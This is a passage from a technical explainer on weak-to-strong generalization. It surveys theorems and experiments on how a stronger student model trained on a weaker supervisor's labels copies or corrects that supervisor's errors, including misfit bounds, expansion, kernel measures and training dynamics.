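Convexity is still a problem for classifiers that output probabilities. A common student is a logistic regression head, which computes a weighted sum of the model's features and converts it to a probability. Suppose one head switches sharply from 0 to 1 when a feature passes 0, and another does so when the same feature passes 10. Their average has two steps, from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, and no single head can produce that shape.

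Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train k heads on the same representation and average their probabilities using learned weights. As k grows, these mixtures come closer to covering the full convex set. For a task with c classes, the theorem then holds with an extra error term of order √(c/k), so increasing k from 1 to 100 makes that term ten times smaller. The theorem also requires that the heads not give probabilities too close to zero.

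### Experiments with classification

Mulgund and Pabbaraju used GPT-2 as the supervisor and the larger GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL as students. The tasks came from four text datasets: BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity. They froze the pretrained models and trained 100 heads on each student with the reverse loss. Every student had a lower test loss than the supervisor. As student size increased, misfit rose and test loss fell on all four datasets.

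They found the same pattern on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with AlexNet as the supervisor and two students built on DINO features. On ImageNet, the larger student was more accurate than Burns and colleagues had reported for the same pair of models.

Gain rose with misfit but was consistently smaller. The students could not represent the tasks perfectly, since they had a substantial test loss even when trained on correct labels. To test whether this caused the shortfall, Mulgund and Pabbaraju replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best student trained on correct labels. Gain and misfit then matched more closely. This supports their explanation, but the gain now measured progress toward that student's predictions, including its mistakes.

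They also varied the number of heads from 1 to 100. As the number increased, the gap between misfit and gain shrank on every dataset except ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so √(c/k) is still above 3 with 100 heads.

These results are about loss, which can improve without any change in the student's answers. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task the supervisor gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4. The cross-entropy falls from 2.30 to 0.92, but both models give the same wrong answer. A student can therefore have a positive misfit and a lower loss than its supervisor while its error agreement remains 100%.

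### Dropping the convexity assumption

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, a paper published at a 2026 conference, proved a version that doesn't require a convex function space or a student that can represent the task. They average over many possible training runs, in which different data produce different supervisors and students. For squared loss, their result is

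student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + 2·√(student error)·√d(S, M)

M is the "posterior mean teacher", the average of the predictions of all the supervisors that could have led to this particular student, with more weight given to likelier supervisors. If the student matches M, the last term disappears and the gain is at least the misfit. The student has then learned what those supervisors have in common and left out their individual variations.

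Researchers usually cannot calculate M, and the last term also contains the student's unknown error, so the formula is more useful for explaining gains than for measuring them.

Xu and colleagues give one example in which the last term does vanish. The supervisor is a linear model with a random coefficient for each input dimension. The student is a linear model on random features, and it has fewer weak labels than there are input dimensions. As the student gets wider, its misfit falls toward

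B(1 − γ)

where B is the variance of the supervisor's coefficients and γ is the number of weak labels divided by the number of input dimensions. With 100 labels and 400 dimensions, the limit is 0.75B. Even an extremely wide student can't copy the whole supervisor, because it has too few labels. This helps because nearly all of the supervisor's coefficients are random variation in this setting, so what the student misses is mostly error. If the missing part contained useful knowledge, the same misfit would be harmful.

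The researchers also fine-tuned whole GPT-2 and Qwen models with ordinary cross-entropy and with a reversed version that puts the student's probabilities first. The reversed loss also rewards confident predictions, so it isn't identical to reverse KL divergence. The reversed loss gave higher accuracy for all six pairs of models on a dataset about helpful replies, but for only one of six on a dataset about harmless replies. When Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B, it raised accuracy from 66.0% to 67.5% on the helpfulness dataset and lowered it from 96.0% to 94.9% on the harmlessness dataset. The loss with the better theoretical guarantee doesn't reliably give higher accuracy.

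### What a misfit value shows

When the misfit is close to zero, the student reproduces its supervisor's predictions on new items almost exactly, including nearly all of the supervisor's errors. This follows from the triangle inequality and needs none of the theorem's assumptions. If the supervisor's squared error is 1 and the misfit is 0.01, the student's squared error must be between (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and (1 + 0.1)² = 1.21. As with error agreement, some of the shared errors may be ones the student would have made anyway.

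A student with a high misfit could be much better or much worse than its supervisor. Yao and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, disagreement with the supervisor limits how far the student's loss can move from the supervisor's in either direction. To treat the misfit as a gain, researchers need evidence that the student can represent the task and has finished fitting the weak labels. A strong ceiling with a low test loss would support the first, and a misfit that stays level with more training and more weak labels would support the second.

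### Why a larger student might copy less

The theorem seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that larger students agreed less with their supervisors. If a large student can represent every function that a small one can, its best fit to the supervisor will have the same misfit as the small student's or lower.

In the worked case, a student that can use only u has a misfit of 1 and an error of 4. A larger student that can use both u and v reproduces the supervisor exactly, with a misfit of 0 and an error of 5. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that the gain disappears whenever the supervisor lies in the student's function space. A larger space may still help if the smaller one can't represent the task, but it should not raise misfit.

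The theory can be reconciled with OpenAI's result if real models' function spaces are not nested. A larger pretrained model has its own features, which may not include everything the smaller one represents. Suppose the supervisor's mistake depends on two features, u and v. A small student with both features copies the whole mistake. A large student that has u, but has a more useful feature unrelated to the mistake in place of v, copies only the part that depends on u. The rise in misfit from GPT-2 Medium to XL fits this explanation, because the researchers trained only the heads, keeping each model's features fixed. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the reverse loss with many heads is hard to minimise and the larger students may have been further from their best fit.

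Limited data could also keep a large student from reaching its closest fit. In an example from Xu and colleagues, misfit remains well above zero even when the student is extremely wide. But misfit still falls as width increases, so a shortage of labels better explains why copying is incomplete than why larger students copy less.

Tendencies learned in pretraining may matter more when researchers fine-tune the whole model. A large network can probably represent both the correct answers and a close imitation of its supervisor, so the size of its function space is a poor guide to which it will learn. A well-pretrained student may already tend toward the correct answers, but the projection theorem doesn't account for the student's starting point. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that existing theory lacks a quantitative account of how pretraining affects what the student learns.

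Researchers could test the nesting explanation by fitting a linear map from the large student's activations to the small student's. If the map is nearly exact on new items, a linear layer on the large student can compute almost anything that one on the small student can. The large student's misfit should then be no higher once both have enough weak labels and training. If it is higher in a short experiment but not in a long one, the cause is limited data or training. If the map is poor, the function spaces are not nested, and misfit can rise with size without contradicting the theorem.

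## Which part of a supervisor's error a given student can absorb

In the worked example for misfit, the student copied only the 2u in its supervisor's error of 2u + v, because it could not use the feature v. A student that could use only v would have copied only the v. In several papers, theorists try to predict which errors a given student will pick up, based on how it treats similar inputs or on what it and its supervisor can represent.

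### Mistakes that are costly to fit

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) tests a very crude supervisor, a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible" and negative if the reverse is true. The rule gives no label otherwise, so it covers only 6% of the reviews.

They trained two students on these labels. One was a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds them up. The other was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

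| Reviews | Accuracy of the rule | Bag-of-words student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Positive, labelled by the rule | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Negative, no label | – | 100% | 85.8% |
| Positive, no label | – | 0% | 74.9% |

The bag-of-words student reproduced the rule, including its mistakes, and labeled all other reviews negative. It could have done much better, since the same kind of classifier reached 84.9% when trained on correct labels. The SentenceBERT student had the same supervisor but corrected more than half of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews.

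Lang and colleagues explain the difference by looking at neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases. One negative review says that watching the film was "an incredible burden", and the rule labels it positive. If the review had said "a horrible burden", the rule would have labelled it negative, which is correct. The bag-of-words student can match both labels because the two versions use different words. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can match only one of the labels.

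A student that can't tell a review from its paraphrases does best by giving them all the majority label. If a review mislabelled "positive" has four paraphrases correctly labelled "negative", answering "negative" for all five matches four labels, while answering "positive" matches only one. For this student, q, the probability that a weak label is wrong given what the student can extract from the input, is 0.2 for all five reviews. The bag-of-words student can tell them apart, so its q is 1 for the mislabelled review and 0 for the others.

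### The expansion condition

For this to work across a whole dataset, correctly labelled items must have enough neighbours among the mislabelled ones. Lang and colleagues call this condition expansion. For example, a supervisor might label 90 of 100 negative reviews correctly and 10 incorrectly. A group of 45 correctly labelled reviews is half of the 90. If 4 of the 10 mislabelled reviews are neighbours of that group, the ratio of the mislabelled fraction to the correctly labelled fraction is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

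The expansion c is the lowest such ratio among the groups that matter, apart from very small ones. A group matters if some student of the given type could answer all of its items correctly and answer their neighbours the same way. Changing the type of student changes which groups matter, so c can change even if the supervisor and the data stay the same.

Let α be the supervisor's error rate on one true class. For a student that fits the weak labels reasonably well and always gives neighbours the same answer,

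student error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

When c is 0, the limit on the student's error is simply its disagreement with the supervisor plus the supervisor's own error, α. A larger c lowers the limit, sometimes below α, in which case the student is guaranteed to improve on its supervisor. A further term allows for items whose neighbours get a different answer, and another version of the theorem requires only that most neighbours get the same answer.

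Measuring c on real data is hard because a sample of reviews rarely contains two paraphrases of the same text. Lang and colleagues therefore generated the neighbours. A paraphrasing model first rewrote a review without using "incredible" or "horrible". GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence to include whichever of the two words the original lacked. A classifier trained on correct labels checked that the sentiment had not changed.

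Finding the group with the lowest ratio exactly is also too slow, so the researchers trained the student five times on different random subsets of the data, calculated the ratio for the group each student produced, and took the lowest.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor error (α) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the weak labels | 0.12 | 0.29 |
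| Limit on student error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Actual student error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The limits come from a slightly sharper version of the formula. They correctly indicate that the student should improve on the rule for negative reviews but might not for positive ones. The student errors and disagreements shown here are the highest of the five runs, so the student looks slightly worse than the rule on positive reviews, though it is slightly better on average.

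With the earlier formula for two-answer tasks, these figures also give a rough estimate of error agreement. The student repeated about 14% of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews and 59% on positive ones. It therefore corrected around 40% of the mistakes on positive reviews, but made about as many new ones.

The measured expansion may be too high, because five students are unlikely to include the worst case. Lang and colleagues also left out the term for inconsistent answers when they calculated the limits. The check requires correct labels to identify the mislabelled reviews, so it can help explain a result but can't predict one on a task that nobody can score.

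Treating paraphrases alike protects a student against a supervisor's mistakes about wording, but not against mistakes about meaning. For example, a supervisor that can't detect sarcasm would probably mislabel both a sarcastic review and most of its paraphrases. Few similar reviews would then have correct labels, so the student could easily learn the mistake. Many human errors are probably mistakes about meaning.

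### What the supervisor cannot learn but the student can

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the two models' internal representations as another way to identify the errors a student can copy. The theory treats fine-tuning as fitting a linear function of a model's fixed activations. It compares the trained student with the strong ceiling, so it covers the harm done by the weak labels rather than errors the student would have made anyway.

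For each model, take the n items that the student trains on and calculate how similar each pair of items is according to that model's activations. The resulting n-by-n table is the model's kernel, K. The researchers keep only the principal components, the directions of variation that a sample of this size can estimate reliably. They then calculate

P = (K/n)(K/n + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of regularization, which discourages the model from fitting weak patterns.

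P filters any list of n labels. It largely preserves patterns that the model can express easily and shrinks the rest. With λ = 0.1, a pattern along a direction of strength 1 keeps 1/1.1 = 91% of its size, while one along a direction of strength 0.01 keeps only 9%.

Let P_w be the supervisor's filter, P_s the student's, and y the list of correct labels. The average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling's is then approximately

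‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

The expression (I − P_w)y is the part of the correct labels that the supervisor can't learn, which is the source of its error. Applying P_s keeps the part of that error that the student can express, which is the part it copies. The rest has little effect on the student's answers to new items.

In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is a random number y with an average square of 1. The student's main feature is y itself, but the supervisor's is a mixture of y and an unrelated number ζ of the same average size:

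supervisor's feature = √0.6·y + √0.4·ζ

The supervisor's best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its error has two parts, a missing 0.4y and an added 0.49ζ, with average squares of 0.16 and 0.24, for a total of 0.40. The student can express the first part, so it also predicts 0.6y. It can't express ζ with its main feature, so its average squared error on new items is only 0.16.

The student in this example also has very many noise features, which it uses to memorise the ζ part of every training label. It therefore fits the weak labels almost perfectly in training, but still drops 60% of the supervisor's error on new items. The part of the error it copies would do no harm if the task were only to predict whether y is positive, since 0.6y always has the same sign as y.

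### A measure that needs no labels

The formula above requires the correct labels, so the researchers instead use the size of the combined filter, ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, which is the largest fraction of any possible set of labels that the filter lets through. Calculating it requires only the inputs and the two models' activations. In each of three experiments, they kept the student fixed and varied the supervisor.

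| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What the student trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three molecular properties | Linear layer |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | Two ethics datasets | Linear layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | SciQ, Amazon Polarity, Cosmos QA | Whole model |

In all three experiments, higher values of the measure correlated with higher student error. The researchers describe the rank correlations as strong (a rank correlation of 1 would mean that both quantities ranked the supervisors in the same order). For Qwen-7B, the correlation was still around 0.6 under the worst settings they tried.

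The measure also tracked student performance better than model size did. When Qwen-7B was trained on labels from the smaller language models, its performance was closely related to the new measure but had little relation to the supervisors' number of activations. In the molecular experiment, some small supervisors with more pretraining produced better students than larger ones with less.

But the measure isn't fully independent of labels. Its four settings determine how many components to keep and how much regularization to assume for each model, and some choices lowered the correlation. For Qwen-7B, the researchers tried different settings on each dataset and reported the best result, and picking the best requires knowing the students' actual errors. They also used activations from throughout Qwen-7B's network because those from the last layer alone worked less well.

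A correlation with student error is also weaker evidence than a correlation with copying would be. A supervisor that can learn more of the task makes fewer mistakes, which lowers both the measure and the student's error. The comparisons with size and dimension don't rule out that the supervisor's own accuracy would predict the student's error equally well. Because each experiment had only one student, the results don't show whether the measure predicts which of several students will copy less from the same supervisor.

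### Transmitted and filtered error

Li and Cai use the same idea to compare several supervisors for one student. They assume squared loss and a linear learning rule, so that the student trained on a supervisor's labels is a fixed linear transformation of those labels. In the simplest case, the student fits everything it can represent and ignores the rest. The supervisor's error then splits into a transmitted part, which the student learns, and a filtered part, which it drops:

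supervisor error = transmitted error + filtered error

student error = ceiling error + transmitted error

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the student's gain is the filtered error minus the ceiling error. If the ceiling is perfect, this becomes the single-supervisor misfit theorem.

This split explains their example in which supervisors with an average error of 5 led to a student error of either 3 or 6. A single supervisor can lead to either result, depending on which part of its error the student can represent. Suppose the ceiling has an error of 2 and the supervisor's error of 5 has one component of size 4 and another of size 1. If the student can represent only the smaller component, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the supervisor's. If it can represent only the larger one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher.

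Li and Cai prove that even a complete record of how large the supervisors' errors are and how they correlate with each other is usually consistent with anything from no transmission to full transmission. In the example, the student's error could be anywhere from 2 to 7.

Choosing the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a serious mistake. Suppose one supervisor has a transmitted error of 0.1 and a filtered error of 10, and another has a transmitted error of 2 and no filtered error. The second is about five times as accurate, but the first is much better for this student. This also helps explain why, in their simulations, accuracy was a poorer guide to a supervisor's value when errors were structured. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from less similar supervisors, which is consistent with this, though their measure of similarity doesn't separate transmitted from filtered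 error.

A supervisor's error can even help a student that doesn't fully fit its labels because of regularization or early stopping. Suppose a student predicts half of any value it trains on. If the correct value is 2 and the label is also 2, the student predicts 1. If the supervisor wrongly gives 4, the student predicts 2, which is correct, because the supervisor's overestimate cancels the amount by which the student underestimates.

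### Dropped errors and dropped truths

When a student disagrees with its supervisor, it may have dropped an error or a truth. Li and Cai show with a small example that even unlimited unlabelled data can't always tell which. Let u, z and v be independent features, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. There are two supervisors:

- Supervisor 1 predicts 2u + z + v, so its student learns 2u + z.
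- Supervisor 2 predicts −2u + z − v, so its student learns −2u + z.

In world A, the correct answer is ½u + v, and in world B it is −½u − v. The inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the students' predictions are the same in both worlds. Each student differs from its supervisor by v or −v, so the misfit is always 1.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
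| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |

In world A, supervisor 1 is right to include v, so its student's error rises by 1 when the student drops it. In world B, v has the wrong sign, so dropping it lowers the student's error by 3. It is therefore better to use supervisor 1 directly in world A and to train a student on its labels in world B, but you can't tell from the unlabelled data which world you are in. Any method that relies on such data will choose wrongly at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds.

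The best weights for training the student on a weighted average of the supervisors' labels also change, from 5/8 and 3/8 in world A to 3/8 and 5/8 in world B. Equal weights are the safest choice, and add 0.25 to the error in either world. Training more students doesn't help, because their predictions would also be the same in both worlds.

In general, disagreement between student and supervisor is therefore not enough to determine whether training removed errors or useful knowledge. On a yes-or-no task, the two models' answers are also not enough to tell corrections from new errors. Any measure that compares only the models' outputs has this limitation, however much data it uses.

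### What can resolve the ambiguity

A small amount of ground truth may be enough. For one supervisor, let W be its prediction, S the student's prediction and T the correct answer. The student's gain is

average of W² − average of S² − 2 × average of T(W − S)

Only the last term needs correct labels, and it is a single average that researchers can estimate from a sample. For supervisor 1, the first two terms are 6 and 5. The average of T(W − S) is 1 in world A, so the gain is 6 − 5 − 2 = −1, and it is −1 in world B, so the gain is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3, as in the table.

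The number of correct labels required depends on how large the gain is compared with the noise, and on how many separate questions the labels are used to answer. In one set of simulations, Li and Cai estimated whether each gain was positive or negative, aiming for a 90% chance of getting them all right. When the student dropped the same thing from every supervisor, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for anything from 2 to 256 supervisors. When it dropped unrelated things, the number rose from 175 to 749 over the same range.

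On a yes-or-no task, researchers can estimate how often the student is right when it disagrees with its supervisor by checking a random sample of the disagreements. The larger student in the earlier invented example disagreed with its supervisor on 222 of 1,000 items and was right on 180 of those, or 81%. Checking 50 disagreements would usually give an estimate between about 70% and 92%, which corresponds to an accuracy gain of 9 to 19 percentage points. This works only if someone can judge the items reliably, which is in doubt when people supervise a system on work they can't fully check.

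Assumptions can sometimes replace labels. If the student can represent the correct answer perfectly, any part of the supervisor's output it fails to reproduce must be error, so the gain is known. Even then, the best way to weight several supervisors may be unknown. Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained also narrows the possibilities, but not always to one.

The label-free measure in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* doesn't contradict Li and Cai's result, because that paper assumes the supervisor learned from correct labels for the same task by a known method, which links its errors to its representation. In Li and Cai's two worlds, the supervisors' errors can have any source, as human raters' errors might. The measure also gives an upper limit over all possible labels, not the actual error on one task.

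Li and Cai's exact results apply only to squared loss and to linear learners, such as a linear layer on fixed activations. All the supervisors must also share one learning rule, with settings that don't depend on the labels. Fine-tuning a whole network meets these conditions only approximately, if at all. The results also don't show how often real supervisors create this ambiguity. But the two worlds do rule out a general method that works without ground truth or further assumptions.

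### How training moves the boundary

Which of the supervisor's errors the student absorbs also depends on how long it trains. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent in a single pass through the data, with an update after each example. The student learns quickly along directions in which its features vary a lot and slowly along the others.

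At the end of training, the student has learned roughly the first k* directions, in order of variance. Their limit on the student's error counts the supervisor's error in full in those directions, because the student copies the supervisor there. In the remaining directions, the limit shrinks the supervisor's error by a factor proportional to δ², where δ is a small number that sets how strictly to define "learned". The cutoff is the last direction whose variance is greater than

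δ·log₂(n) / (4·γ·n)

where n is the number of weak labels and γ is the initial step size.

Suppose the variance of direction k is 1/k², and δ and γ are both 0.1. The cutoff is at direction 20 with 1,000 weak labels and at direction 54 with 10,000. Doubling the step size with 1,000 labels moves the cutoff from 20 to 28. For a student whose variance falls more slowly, as 1/k^1.5, the cutoff is at direction 54 with only 1,000 labels. More data, larger steps and greater capacity each let the student copy more of the same supervisor's error.

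Training too briefly is also harmful. When the task depends on only the first few directions, Wu and colleagues estimate the student's error as the error inherited from the supervisor, which grows with each direction learned, plus the damped error from the remaining directions, which falls as k* rises. The next table shows their estimate for a task with 10 relevant directions and a supervisor trained on 10,000 examples. Variance falls as 1/k² for both models, and all constants are set to 1.

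| Directions learned (k*) | Inherited error | Damped error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.0110 |
| 21 | 0.0021 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 |
| 50 | 0.0050 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

The supervisor's error on this scale is 0.0100. The student does best at about 21 directions and has lost its whole advantage by 100. The active-bottleneck result is similar for students that train to convergence, where the number of weak labels limits how much they copy.

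Stopping training at the right point can't remove every kind of error. If the correct answer is 3u + 2v and the supervisor can use only u, its best prediction is 3u. A student that can use both features will also learn 3u, however many weak labels it sees. Wu and colleagues call this error an alignment bias. It comes from the part of the task that the student can represent and the supervisor can't, which the kernel measure also tries to capture.

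Their proof that a student can beat its supervisor assumes that both models can represent the task perfectly, which rules out this bias. The remaining supervisor errors come from limited, noisy training data. So the proof doesn't cover mistakes a small model makes because the task is beyond it, or mistakes people make because they lack the relevant knowledge.

The analysis also suggests that capacity alone doesn't make a good student. A student with more usable directions can copy more of the supervisor's noise, so it also needs to concentrate what matters for the task in a few of them. In an experiment with AlexNet as the supervisor and several pretrained image models as students, the students that needed fewer directions for the task were more accurate and recovered more of the performance gap. They also differed in architecture and pretraining, so concentration may not have been the cause.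 Still, concentration might explain why a larger pretrained model would copy less of the supervisor's error than a smaller one, even though it could represent more of it.
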